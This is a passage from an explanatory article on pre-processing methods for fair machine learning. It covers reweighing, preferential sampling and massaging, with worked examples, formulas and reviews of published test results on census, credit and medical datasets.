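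Capping the weights leaves some of the disparity in place. With a cap of 10, the group's weighted positive rate would be 11% instead of 20%. Merging small groups is another option, but it hides differences between them. Ionescu and colleagues did not examine combinations of attributes, but they warn that small groups and extreme weights may increase the side effects of reweighing.

### Giving every cell the same total weight

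Yu and colleagues study two alternatives to the standard formula. One makes the weight proportional to 1/N(s, y), so that all four cells count equally. For the job applicants, with the weights scaled to add up to ten, the results are:

| Cell | Reweighing | Proportional to 1/N(s, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Rejected women | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Hired men | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Rejected men | 2 | 2.5 |
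| Weighted hiring rate | 60% | 50% |

The disparity is zero in both columns, but the alternative always sets the overall positive rate to 50%. That is a small change here, but in the census income data only about 24% of people have the desirable label, so the weights would roughly double their share and the model would predict high incomes much more often. This conflicts with Kamiran and Calders's assumption that the overall positive rate should stay about the same.

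The other alternative is N(s)/N(s, y), which also makes half of each group positive but keeps each group's total weight proportional to its size. The two alternatives are equivalent for the job applicants because there are as many men as women, but they differ for the group of 500 with five positive records. Standard reweighing gives each of the five a weight of 20. On the same scale, N(s)/N(s, y) gives each a weight of 50, and 1/N(s, y) gives each a weight of 500.

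Yu and colleagues chose these weights for a different goal. They assume that the labels are correct and want equalized odds, which means that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Their argument starts from a property of logistic regression. If the model can adjust its predictions for each group separately, its weighted errors within each group add up to zero. When positive and negative records have equal total weight, it follows that

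average score of positive records + average score of negative records = 1

in every group. A model therefore can't give one group higher scores than another among both positive and negative records. But it can still be more accurate for one group, with higher scores for its positive records and lower scores for its negative ones, so the weights do not guarantee equalized odds. They can also cost accuracy, which on the census data was 81% with either alternative and 84% with standard reweighing.

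### Newer ways to choose the weights

Several recent methods still weight records but replace the formula. FairWASP, from 2024, restricts the weights to whole numbers so that any learning algorithm can use them, because a record with a weight of 2 can be duplicated and one with a weight of 0 can be deleted. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), FairWASP searches for weights that satisfy demographic parity while keeping the dataset as close as possible to the original. Unlike uniform sampling, it does not choose records at random.

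Xi and Yu's FairReweighing extends the formula to regression, where the model predicts a quantity such as a crime rate. Counting doesn't work there because an exact value may occur only once. FairReweighing instead estimates how densely the records cluster around each value, either by counting neighbours within a fixed distance or by placing a small bell curve on each record and adding up the curves. The weight is still the expected density divided by the observed density. The protected attribute can also be a quantity, such as age.

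In their test on the communities and crime data, the protected attribute was each community's racial composition. Among communities with the same true crime rate, a measure of how strongly the predictions depended on racial composition fell from 0.205 to 0.011. The share of the variation in crime that the model explained fell from 63% to 53%. On two classification tasks, the method gave exactly the same results as ordinary reweighing.

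Saini and colleagues keep one weight per cell but search for the best values with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights between 0 and 2, trains a model with each set, and measures the model's predictive performance and fairness. It then combines and randomly alters the better sets and repeats the process. The user chooses from the resulting sets, which offer different compromises between performance and fairness. In tests on eleven datasets, the evolved weights beat the standard ones most often when the fairness goal was demographic parity.

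The search takes a lot of computation. Each set of weights requires ten rounds of training, so trying 100 sets in each of 50 generations would take 50,000 rounds. The upper limit of 2 also rules out some of the weights that the standard formula produces, such as the weight of 20 in the example above.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives different weights to people in the same cell. It first trains an ordinary model, then uses the model's gradients to estimate how removing each record would change the loss for each group. One version of the method gives the same reduced weight to every record whose removal would help the deprived group and harm the favoured one. The other uses a broader test, based on the difference between a record's effects on the two groups, and sets a separate weight for each record. Both versions limit how much predictive performance may fall and finish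 by retraining the model with the new weights.

With logistic regression on seven datasets, each version reduced four measures of unfairness by about half on average. Because the method only lowers weights, no record counts more than once, which avoids the extreme weights of small cells. But the four counts are no longer enough to calculate the weights, which depend on a trained model and the features of every record.

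## Massaging and preferential sampling: changing the records nearest the decision boundary

Unlike reweighing and uniform sampling, which treat everyone in a cell alike, massaging and preferential sampling target people near the decision boundary, where a model's prediction changes from "rejected" to "hired". Massaging changes some of these people's labels. Preferential sampling deletes some of their records and copies others, leaving all labels unchanged.

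Both methods need a ranker, a model that scores each record by its estimated probability of the desirable label. The four cell counts are no longer enough, because the ranker also needs everyone's features. It must score everyone in a cell on the same scale so that the method can rank them.

### Massaging step by step

1. Train a ranker on the original training data and score every record.
2. List the members of the deprived group who have the undesirable label, from the highest score down. Kamiran and Calders call them promotion candidates.
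3. List the members of the favoured group who have the desirable label, from the lowest score up. These are the demotion candidates.
4. Calculate M, the number of labels to change in each list.
5. Give the first M promotion candidates the desirable label and the first M demotion candidates the undesirable one.
6. Train any classifier on the changed data.

With a naive Bayes ranker, the ten job applicants produce these lists:

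| Promotion candidates (rejected women) | Score | Demotion candidates (hired men) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 7: native, high school, education | 40% | No. 4: non-native, high school, healthcare | 69% |
| No. 6: non-native, university, education | 2% | No. 2: native, university, board | 89% |
| No. 9: non-native, university, education | 2% | No. 1: native, high school, board | 98% |
| | | No. 3: native, high school, board | 98% |

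M is 1 in this example, so applicant 7 becomes "hired" and applicant 4 becomes "rejected". Three of the five women and three of the five men now have the desirable label.

### How many labels to change

Each exchange adds one positive label to the deprived group and takes one from the favoured group. After M exchanges, the remaining disparity is

disparity − M / N(deprived) − M / N(favoured) = disparity − M × N / (N(deprived) × N(favoured))

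The two fractions combine in this way because the sizes of the two groups add up to N. Setting the result to zero gives

M = disparity × N(deprived) × N(favoured) / N

For the job applicants, M = 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1. If M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a very small disparity in the other direction.

Their census income data has 16,192 women and 32,650 men, with a disparity of 19.45 points. M is therefore 0.1945 × 16,192 × 32,650 / 48,842, or 2,106 after rounding up. Massaging changes 4,212 labels, 8.6% of all labels.

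The change is larger for women than that average suggests. About 11% of the women and 30% of the men in the data have high incomes, and massaging changes labels until the rate of high-income labels is 24% for both. More than half of the women labelled as high earners after massaging had low recorded incomes, and about a fifth of the high-earning men are relabelled as low earners.

Even so, 4,212 is the smallest number of changes that removes the disparity and keeps the overall positive rate the same. This follows from the proof of Kamiran and Calders's formula for the accuracy lost in making a classifier fair (their Theorem 1). They start from a perfect classifier and ask which errors reduce the disparity. Only a wrong yes in the deprived group or a wrong no in the favoured group does. The opposite errors lower accuracy and widen the gap. If the overall positive rate must stay fixed, the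 solution with the fewest errors has M of each kind, so the accuracy loss in the formula equals the share of labels that massaging changes, 2M / N.

In the census data, women make up 33.2% of the records and men 66.8%, so the formula gives an accuracy loss of 2 × 0.332 × 0.668 × 19.45 = 8.6 points, or 0.44 points for each point of disparity removed. The loss per point of disparity is highest, at 0.5, when the groups are the same size.

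If the overall positive rate may change, relabeling only people in the smaller group takes fewer label changes. Narrowing the gap by one percentage point then means relabeling 1% of that group. For the census data, closing the gap means promoting 3,150 women and demoting nobody, which changes 6.4% of the labels. But this raises the overall positive rate from 24% to 30%, so it doesn't suit a bank with a fixed amount to lend.

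A newer method of label correction, *GFLC* (2025), lets the user leave some of the disparity in place. The user sets a tolerance D, and the method changes labels only in groups whose positive rate differs from the overall rate by more than D, as a proportion of the overall rate. When D is zero, it changes as many labels as massaging does. With D = 10%, the census data would need about 1,720 promotions and 1,320 demotions, leaving a disparity of just under 5 points. The rule also works for more than two groups.

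### Why the methods choose borderline records

One reason is accuracy. The cost in Theorem 1 applies to a perfect classifier. A real classifier loses less, because some of the predictions that change were wrong to begin with. Kamiran and Calders show that if the changes are random among people with the same group and prediction, the expected cost is the amount from Theorem 1 multiplied by

2 × accuracy − 1

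At an accuracy of 85%, the factor is 0.7. Choosing the least certain predictions should reduce the loss of accuracy further. When a model estimates a 52% chance that someone is positive, changing its prediction is almost as likely to correct an error as to cause one. In Kamiran and Calders's tests on the census data, changes based on scores reduced accuracy considerably less than random changes did. These tests changed a finished model's predictions, but the same argument applies to choosing borderline training labels.

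The other reason is that Kamiran and Calders assume prejudice affects close cases most. This is plausible for an employer who would hire an outstanding woman but prefers the man when a man and a woman are about equally good, and less plausible for one who doesn't read women's applications.

### Preferential sampling

Preferential sampling gives each cell the same target size as uniform sampling, N(s) × N(y) / N, but uses the ranker to decide which records to copy or delete. In Kamiran and Calders's illustration with 40 records, all four targets are 10:

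| Cell | Records | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived, positive | 8 | 10 | Copy the two with the lowest scores |
| Deprived, negative | 12 | 10 | Delete the two with the highest scores |
| Favoured, positive | 12 | 10 | Delete the two with the lowest scores |
| Favoured, negative | 8 | 10 | Copy the two with the highest scores |

After copying a record, the method moves it and its copy to the end of the cell's list, so no record gets a second copy until every other record in the cell has had one. The article's pseudocode appears to contain mistakes. For example, the line that enlarges the cell of negative records in the favoured group uses a weight from the deprived group. The description in the text is a better guide for programming the method.

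In the example, 36 of the 40 original records remain, compared with about 26 on average under uniform sampling. The result also stays the same from run to run unless the ranker changes.

If both methods use the same ranker, preferential sampling deletes the people whose labels massaging would change, apart from rounding, in any dataset. This is because both methods have to shrink the same two cells by M. M is 2 for these 40 records, and both methods select the same four people. Massaging keeps them with the opposite label, while preferential sampling replaces them with copies of other borderline people who already had that label. Among the ten applicants, preferential sampling deletes numbers 7 and 4 and copies number 8, the hired woman with the lower score, and number 5, the only rejected man.

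On the census data, preferential sampling deletes 4,212 records and adds as many copies, although Kamiran and Calders say that it usually has to copy or delete only a few. The group of high-earning women has only about 1,770 records and needs 2,106 more, so each of its records appears at least twice.

Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, compared preferential sampling with reweighing and uniform resampling on five datasets. The table shows the women's selection rate divided by the men's for the census income data, where 1 means demographic parity:

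| Model | No correction | Reweighing | Uniform | Preferential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.12 |
| Random forest | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.07 |

Preferential sampling came much closer to parity and twice went past it. But it made the models far better at identifying high-earning women than high-earning men. The women's true positive rate was 61% to 77% higher than the men's, whereas without any correction it was 7% to 9% lower. If the income labels are correct, preferential sampling created a large new inequality between people who deserve the same prediction.

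Cavus and Yardimci focused on recourse, which is how much rejected applicants would have to change about themselves to be accepted. They conclude that preferential sampling makes recourse fairer too, and suggest that the extra borderline records from the deprived group are the reason. They report that it reduced the gaps between groups in the number of features an applicant must change and in the margin by which the changed application passes. The evidence is weak, because the differences between the methods were not statistically significant on either measure.

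### Choosing the ranker and the learner

The ranker and the final classifier can be different kinds of model. The first version of massaging used naive Bayes for both. Kamiran and Calders later tried many combinations and reported broadly similar results. The ranker may use the protected attribute, because it only orders people within each group and is not used after training.

A ranker that fits the training labels too closely can't be used to identify borderline records. For example, a decision tree that reproduces all ten hiring decisions gives every rejected woman a score of 0% and every hired man 100%. The usual remedy is to score each record with a model trained on other records. This is easy in the software package *fairmodels* (2021), because its version of preferential sampling takes a list of probabilities from the user instead of training a ranker.

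Two equally accurate rankers can also select different people for relabeling. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) studied sets of models with nearly the same accuracy and found that even a small tolerance in accuracy allowed many individual predictions to change, mostly for people near the decision boundary. Massaging takes its candidates from the same region, so an arbitrary choice of ranker may determine whose label changes. Comparing the lists from several rankers would show how much the selection depends on the ranker.

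Kamiran and Calders found that massaging lowers both disparity and accuracy more with unstable learners, such as decision trees, than with stable ones, such as naive Bayes. A learner is unstable if small changes in the training data can change the resulting model a lot.

Kamiran and Calders tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the majority label among the k most similar training records. With k = 1, a relabelled record alone determines the prediction for anyone closest to it, whereas with k = 19 the other 18 neighbours can outvote it. As k rose from 1 to 19, both disparity and accuracy increased, though disparity stayed below 4 points and accuracy varied by no more than 2. They recommend an unstable learner if low disparity is the priority and a stable one if accuracy is. However, a learner that is sensitive to deliberately changed labels is also sensitive to accidental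 errors in the data.

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, tested massaging separately on the census data, with logistic regression as the ranker and three different learners. None of the models used sex as a feature. Each entry shows the result without massaging and then with it:

| Learner | Accuracy | Selection rate | Disparity (points) | Disparity as a share of the maximum |
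|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84.9% → 83.5% | 20% → 22% | 17.6 → 6.9 | 60% → 21% |
| Naive Bayes | 81.4% → 81.5% | 14% → 15% | 10.9 → 6.8 | 51% → 30% |
| Decision tree | 85.0% → 83.5% | 20% → 23% | 17.9 → 6.1 | 62% → 18% |

A classifier that selects few people can't have a large disparity, so the last column divides each disparity by the largest one possible at the same selection rate, which occurs when every man is selected before any woman. After massaging, the three disparities look similar in percentage points. As a share of the maximum, the remaining disparity is largest for naive Bayes and smallest for the decision tree, as expected from Kamiran and Calders's finding.

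The accuracy losses are far below the 8.6 points that a perfect classifier would lose, partly because 6 or 7 points of disparity remain. Žliobaitė also varied the cut-off score and found that massaging removed the disparity imprecisely and reversed it at some selection rates. An organisation that sets its own cut-off should therefore measure the disparity at that cut-off.

### The objection to changing labels

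Massaging trains a classifier on labels that the organisation has knowingly changed from those in its records. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), which proposes a weighting method, warns that this may be illegal because it can be interpreted as training on falsified data. Kamiran and Calders themselves describe massaging as "rather intrusive" and present reweighing as a way to avoid changing labels.

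The objection is stronger for labels that record facts than for labels that record decisions. "Rejected" is an employer's decision, and someone who changes it to "hired" is expressing the view that the decision should have been different. An income below $50,000 or an unpaid loan is a fact, so relabelling a borrower who defaulted as one who repaid makes the record false, even if it helps to produce a classifier that meets a legal requirement.

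The usual reply is that only the training labels change. The organisation keeps its original records, and nobody in them gains or loses a job. The Python package scikit-fair can enforce this separation by running massaging only while a model is being trained. In their experiments, Kamiran and Calders always kept the original labels in the test data, so massaging could not improve its measured accuracy by changing the test labels.

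This reply addresses the charge of distorted results but leaves open whether massaging changes the right people's labels. Testing against the original labels can't settle this if those labels are biased. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) warn in *How to be fair?* that changing the wrong people's labels can move the data even further from what a fair process would have produced.

An American healthcare algorithm used patients' medical costs to measure how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Massaging would probably not repair such data well, because a ranker trained on costs would promote the Black patients who came closest to having high costs, and they might not be the sickest.

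*Decision-centric fairness* (2025) uses the promotion half of massaging to add bias to test data rather than remove it. It trains a classifier, ranks one group's negative records by score, and changes the labels of the highest-scoring records to positive. Whether this adds or removes bias depends on whether the original labels were right, which the procedure can't determine.

Kamiran and Calders's choice of borderline records is a guess about who was mislabelled, which is in some tension with their refusal to make such guesses when they measure accuracy.

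The guess is a good one if prejudice affects everyone in a group equally. Suppose an employer rejects every unsuitable woman and, at random, half of the suitable ones. Among women whose features make them 90% likely to be suitable, 45% get the job, and 82% of those rejected were suitable. Among women who are 30% likely to be suitable, that share is only 18%. So the rejected women with the highest scores, whom massaging promotes first, are the most likely to have been wronged.

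The guess fails if some members of the group suffered more discrimination than others. Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024), in *Reranking individuals*, use the term within-group bias for scores that rank people of the same group in the wrong order. Applicants 6 and 9, the two non-native women with university degrees, may be an example. Their scores are only 2%, but the ranker learned those scores from the decisions of the employer who rejected them. If the employer was most prejudiced against women like them, massaging would give its one promotion to someone else and leave the worst injustice in the data.

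Massaging to reduce the disparity by sex can increase the disparity by another protected attribute. In the same example, massaging promotes applicant 7, who is native, and demotes applicant 4, who is not. All six natives are then labelled "hired" and all four non-natives "rejected", so the disparity by ethnicity grows from 58 points to 100. Reweighing by sex raised it to 70. The simplest rule that fits the massaged data is to hire only natives, and deleting sex and its proxies led to the same rule.

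Preferential sampling produces the same 100-point gap. It avoids false labels, but it removes the same two people's records and adds copies of the records of a hired native and a rejected non-native. Someone who objects to massaging because it alters the evidence might also object to deleting inconvenient records.

Kamiran and Calders also discuss a method by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini that chooses which labels to change by comparing each applicant with the most similar people in each group. If those in the favoured group received clearly better decisions, the method treats the applicant as a victim of discrimination and changes the label. It continues until the labels are consistent, whereas massaging stops as soon as the two groups' rates are equal. Kamiran and Calders think the resulting data may be legally preferable, but they consider it unclear whether a classifier trained on the data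 would be free of disparity. Local massaging, a variant of massaging, also takes legitimate differences into account by correcting only the part of the gap that a feature such as job type does not explain.

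## Testing the result, and what published tests found

Balanced training data can still lead to unbalanced predictions, so a method has to prove itself on people whose records played no part in training. Kamiran and Calders used ten-fold cross-validation, which works as follows:

1. Divide the records at random into ten equal parts, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. Use only the other nine to calculate the weights, or to train the ranker and choose which records to relabel, copy or delete.
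3. Train the classifier on the nine altered folds and predict the outcomes in the untouched one.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, so that every record gets one prediction from a model that never saw it.
5. Combine the predictions and compare them with the original labels.

Running the same procedure on unaltered training data shows how much the correction changed.

Kamiran and Calders reported accuracy and disparity, but a useless classifier can look acceptable on both measures. In the census income data, a classifier that rejects everyone has a disparity of zero and an accuracy of 76%, because 76% of the people have low incomes. Saini and colleagues give a subtler example with six people. A model accepts three of the four people in one group and neither of the two in the other. After reweighing, it accepts only one of the four. The disparity falls from 75 points to 25 and accuracy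 stays at 67%, but two people have lost their acceptance and nobody has gained one. Ionescu and colleagues warn that errors can also shift to the smaller group without a visible change in overall accuracy. A test should therefore report each group's selection rate, false negative rate and false positive rate as well.

The measured disparity is unreliable when a group is small. Its standard error is

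√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are their sizes in the test data. The margin of error is about twice that. If 30% of the German credit data serves as the test set, it contains only about 57 people aged 25 or younger. At selection rates of about 70%, the margin is 13 points in either direction, which is more than the 11-point disparity of Kamiran and Calders's decision tree on that dataset. With cross-validation on all 48,842 census records, the margin is about 0.7 points.

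Repeating the test with new random splits shows how much the result depends on the split. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) ran each experiment with 20 random seeds. It also set aside 20% of the records for adjusting cut-offs and a separate 20% for the final test. Without a separate set for adjustments, if someone tries 100 settings and reports the best test result, that result is partly due to luck.

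### How a test can show a false success

One common mistake is to resample the data before splitting it into folds. Preferential sampling on the census data leaves at least two copies of every high-earning woman's record. If the folds are random, a record in the test fold has a copy in the training folds at least 90% of the time. A nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1 will find the copy and repeat its label, so it will seem to recognise about 90% of high-earning women even if it has learned nothing about them. The same happens for low-earning men, the other cell that the method enlarges, so the mistake inflates the classifier's measured accuracy on the people the correction is supposed to help it classify.

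The other mistake is to measure disparity on weighted data. A classifier that repeats all ten of the employer's hiring decisions hires four of the five men and two of the five women, a disparity of 40 points. With the reweighing weights, the hired men count as 4 × 0.75 = 3 people and the hired women as 2 × 1.5 = 3, out of five in each group. The weighted disparity is zero, although the classifier is exactly as biased as the employer. Resampled test data has the same problem, because a classifier that predicts every label in it correctly will have no disparity.

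### The first large comparison

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on three main datasets: the census income data, 60,420 records from the Dutch census of 2001, and 1,994 American communities labelled by their rate of violent crime. They combined reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling and two versions of massaging with five learners: naive Bayes, a decision tree, and nearest-neighbour classifiers with k = 1, 3 and 7. They ran all the learners with default settings.

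On the census income data, preferential sampling reduced the decision tree's disparity from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The tree could use sex when making predictions, which breaks Kamiran and Calders's own rule, but they describe the results without it as very similar. When the nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 7 could not use sex, preferential sampling reduced its disparity from 17.93 points to 0.11.

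Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of low disparity and high accuracy. Reweighing and uniform sampling came next, and reweighing kept accuracy high. Almost every combination did better than deleting sex and its proxies. On the other two datasets, Kamiran and Calders report that disparity fell considerably, from around 40 points, with very little loss of accuracy.

They also compared their methods with two that change the learning algorithm, looking only at results with a disparity between 0 and 4 points. Pre-processing clearly beat a modified naive Bayes classifier and did about as well as a modified decision tree.

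The comparison shows that the selection rates for men and women came closer together. It doesn't include separate error rates for the two groups, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers selected the right women.

### Why the loss of accuracy was small

The decision tree lost 1.75 points of accuracy when its disparity was reduced by 13.16 points. By Kamiran and Calders's Theorem 1, a perfect classifier would have lost at least 5.8 points for the same reduction. Part of the difference follows from their Theorem 2, which shows that randomly changing an imperfect classifier's predictions lowers accuracy by only (2 × accuracy − 1) times as much as making the same changes to a perfect classifier's predictions.

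At an accuracy of 86%, a random change makes a correct prediction wrong 86% of the time and a wrong prediction correct 14% of the time, so on average it loses 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72 correct predictions. Random changes would therefore be expected to lower the decision tree's accuracy by 0.72 × 5.8, or 4.2 points. If the overall rate of positive predictions is allowed to change, random changes within the smaller group alone would lower accuracy by 3.1 points. Both figures are still well above 1.75.

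The rest of the explanation is that the changes targeted uncertain predictions, and changing these lowers accuracy less. When Kamiran and Calders gave men and women in the census data different cut-off scores, so that the least certain predictions changed first, the first reductions in disparity lowered accuracy very little. Further reductions lowered it more as the method ran out of uncertain cases.

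They treat these results as an upper limit, because a classifier with separate cut-offs has to know each applicant's sex. Preferential sampling and massaging probably get some of the same benefit because they change only borderline training records. The accuracy they lose for each point of disparity removed seems fairly stable. In Žliobaitė's separate test of massaging, the decision tree lost 1.5 points of accuracy for an 11.8-point reduction in disparity, nearly the same rate.

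### Scores for the data and scores for the predictions

Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, introduce FairPrep, software for comparing pre-processing methods under the same conditions. Besides reweighing, it includes three methods that change the features:

- The disparate impact remover adjusts feature values until their distribution is the same in both groups, while keeping each person's rank within their own group.
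- Learned fair representations replace each person's features with a description in terms of a set of prototypes, chosen to hide the group but preserve what is useful for prediction.
- Optimised pre-processing randomly alters features and labels, with probabilities chosen to reduce disparity while limiting how much any record changes.

FairPrep scores the altered data first, then the predictions of a model trained on it. The table gives the scores for the data. Each entry shows the label disparity in points, then the share of positive labels. COMPAS is a dataset about American criminal defendants, used to predict whether they will reoffend.

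| Method | Census income | COMPAS | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 (24%) | 13.5 (53%) | 7.5 (70%) |
| Reweighing | 0 (24%) | 0 (53%) | 0 (70%) |
| Disparate impact remover | 19.5 (24%) | 13.5 (53%) | 7.5 (70%) |
| Learned fair representations | 4.3 (10%) | 0.8 (3%) | 0 (100%) |
| Optimised pre-processing | 5.0 (25%) | 5.4 (53%) | 5.2 (69%) |

Reweighing's formula guarantees a disparity of zero in any dataset without empty cells, so its perfect scores are not evidence that it works. The disparate impact remover changes only features, which can't change the disparity in the labels, so its scores are equally uninformative. They don't support the conclusion of Oldfield and colleagues that it has little effect on its own.

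The table shows that learned fair representations can produce data that a model can't learn much from. In the German data, the method removed the disparity by giving everyone the good label, and in COMPAS it left only 3% of the labels positive.

Oldfield and colleagues show only one comparison of predictions, between logistic regressions trained on the census data with and without reweighing. They tried every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99. With reweighing, disparity stayed closer to zero across that range, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive cases and on negative cases) was about the same as without it.

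The ratio of women's to men's positive rates can differ greatly between the reweighed training labels and the model's predictions. In the census data, reweighing raises this ratio from 0.36 to 1 for the labels, but in Cavus and Yardimci's tests it reached only 0.56 to 0.63 for the predictions.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored the predictions for three of the methods on four datasets. They worked mainly with differentially private synthetic data, which are artificial records generated from statistics with enough random noise that no single person has much influence on them. They tested the resulting models on real records. Reweighing was the most dependable method. It reduced disparity more than it reduced differences in true positive rates, and it lowered accuracy somewhat. The disparate impact remover again made little difference, this time on a measure that could have detected one, although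 Angelozzi and Arcolezi suspect that their data preparation did not meet its requirements. Learned fair representations brought disparity closest to zero but greatly reduced accuracy, and in some COMPAS runs they left only one class, so no model could be trained.

Methods that adjust a finished model's predictions gave the best compromises in this benchmark. Kamiran and Calders would rule out any that need to know each person's group at the time of the decision.

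### Equal selection or equal errors

Cavus and Yardimci's results allow a direct comparison of reweighing, uniform sampling and preferential sampling on real data. Three of their five datasets had a large gap to correct: census income, credit-card clients in Taiwan, and home-equity loan applicants grouped by length of credit history. They used three kinds of model on each dataset, which gives nine comparisons.

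Preferential sampling came closest to equal selection rates in seven of the nine comparisons and tied with reweighing in another, but it never came closest to equal true positive rates. Reweighing or uniform sampling came closest on that measure in all six comparisons on the Taiwanese and home-equity data. For example, with logistic regression on the Taiwanese data, women's true positive rate was 0.73 times men's before any correction, 0.91 times after reweighing and 1.36 times after preferential sampling. On the census data, no method clearly improved on leaving the data unchanged. The ratios have no margins of error, so small differences between them mean little. There are also no accuracy figures, so it is unknown how much accuracy the methods sacrifice.

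The strongest evidence that reweighing can equalise errors comes from medicine. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) used records of 366,825 outpatient treatments for opioid addiction in the United States to predict which patients would drop out early, so that clinics could offer them more support. They trained their models on 70% of the records, tested them on the rest and averaged the results of ten runs. The table shows the gaps in false positive rates, in percentage points, before and after reweighing, by race (Black and White patients) and by age (patients over 55 and younger ones).

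| Model | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 → 1.4 | 10.8 → 2.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 → 4.5 | 8.7 → 0.4 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 → 3.2 | 5.3 → 7.5 |
| Neural network | 28.3 → 4.3 | 4.4 → 7.4 |

Before reweighing, the models wrongly predicted dropout far more often for Black patients than for White patients. Reweighing removed most of that gap in all four models. This fits Xi and Yu's result that the weights equalise error rates when people with the same label have similar features in both groups. The models were also weak, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.69, and may have relied heavily on race and its proxies because they lacked better information. Deleting race and the other protected attributes hardly changed overall performance but left gaps between the groups.

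The results for age are less clear. Wang and colleagues write that reweighing reduced the age gap, but the gap grew for gradient boosting and the neural network. A different measure, the ratio of the lowest to the highest false positive rate among three age groups, improved for both models. The smaller gaps also often came with more errors for one of the two groups compared, and sometimes for both.

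One weakness of the test is that each record represents a treatment, not a person, so someone who entered treatment twice could be in both the training data and the test data.

Wang and colleagues also tried separate cut-offs for each group. These produced smaller racial gaps than reweighing did in the first three models but left a gap of 20 points in the neural network. The researchers suggest the network's scores were too close to 0 or 1 for a different cut-off to change many predictions.

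### Tests in which reweighing did poorly

In *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applications from a privileged and a disadvantaged group. The privileged group was wealthier and more likely to have a job. They varied the share of privileged applicants from 50% to 80%, and how strongly prejudice distorted the applicants' scores, from no distortion to a 60% bonus for one group and a 60% penalty for the other. Four values of each gave 16 scenarios.

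With a gradient-boosting model trained on all the data together, reweighing ranked second in fairness in nine of 16 scenarios. An in-processing method that forces the model towards demographic parity ranked first in all 16. Reweighing usually improved fairness only slightly, and it reduced predictive performance in every scenario. Inácio and colleagues also tried a simpler weighting, 1.5 for everyone in the disadvantaged group and 0.5 for everyone else, which never ranked first or second in fairness. This is expected, because giving everyone in a group the same weight leaves the group's approval rate unchanged.

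The lost performance is hard to interpret because the simulated prejudice also affected the labels used for scoring. A simulation can avoid this problem because the unbiased labels are known. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which uses massaging as one of its baselines, includes a model trained on unbiased features and labels as an upper limit.

Saini and colleagues found no significant difference between standard reweighing and no weighting. They tested random forests on 20 random splits of each of eleven datasets. For every split and method, they trained 1,000 models, kept those that no other model beat on both accuracy and fairness, and measured how much of the range of possible results these covered. By this measure, weights found by a genetic algorithm beat both standard reweighing and no weighting on ten of the eleven datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only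 two when the fairness goal was based on false negative rates.

This measure puts standard reweighing at a disadvantage. The genetic algorithm could try 1,000 different sets of weights, while standard reweighing had one set and 1,000 random seeds, so it could hardly cover a wide range. The genetic algorithm can also gain from useless models, because a model trained with zero weight on all positive records rejects everyone and so has zero disparity. Saini and colleagues also chose the best models by their scores on the test data, which makes the results for all three methods somewhat too good. Their finding gives reason to doubt that standard weights do much for random forests, which can fit most training records regardless of the weights, but it does not show that the weights fail with simpler models.

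### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on whether the labels are reliable. If they are, and the aim is equal error rates in both groups, reweighing is the best starting point. It suits logistic regression especially well, because the model can't fit every record and accepts weights directly. In the opioid data, logistic regression also had the smallest remaining gap by race.

If the labels record biased decisions and the aim is equal selection rates, preferential sampling and massaging are stronger. Both work well with decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Preferential sampling also did well with random forests and gradient boosting in Cavus and Yardimci's tests. Anyone using either method should check the true positive rates, because a classifier can go from rejecting qualified women to rejecting qualified men. Uniform sampling is mainly a substitute for reweighing when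 the learner doesn't accept weights. These tests give little reason to use the disparate impact remover or learned fair representations, and optimised pre-processing still lacks a comparable test of its predictions.

Published results differ on whether reweighing lowers performance. Oldfield and colleagues saw no loss of balanced accuracy on the census data, while Inácio and colleagues saw performance fall in every scenario. Results also differ on how pre-processing compares with changing the learning algorithm. Kamiran and Calders found pre-processing as good or better, but they compared it with early methods, and the newer in-processing method in the loan simulation was clearly fairer. These tests differ in their data, learners and measures all at once, so they can't settle either question. An organisation can get a more useful answer by running two or three of the methods on its own records.

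## Who bears the cost when the groups' true rates differ

Reweighing, massaging and both kinds of sampling remove the whole gap between the groups' rates of positive labels, whatever caused it. This can correct the error if one group's labels are wrong, but if the labels are right and the groups really differ, the model learns false rates and makes wrong predictions for some people. Research on postpartum depression offers evidence of both situations.

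### Missing cases or a real difference

Suppose a hospital wants to identify new mothers at risk of depression so that staff can offer them support. It has records of 1,000 White and 1,000 Black women, and the share with a diagnosis is 20% among the White women and 12% among the Black women. At least two explanations fit these records:

| | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis on record | 20% | 12% |
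| Weighted rate after reweighing | 16% | 16% |
| True rate if staff missed cases among Black women | 20% | 20% |
| True rate if the records are accurate | 20% | 12% |

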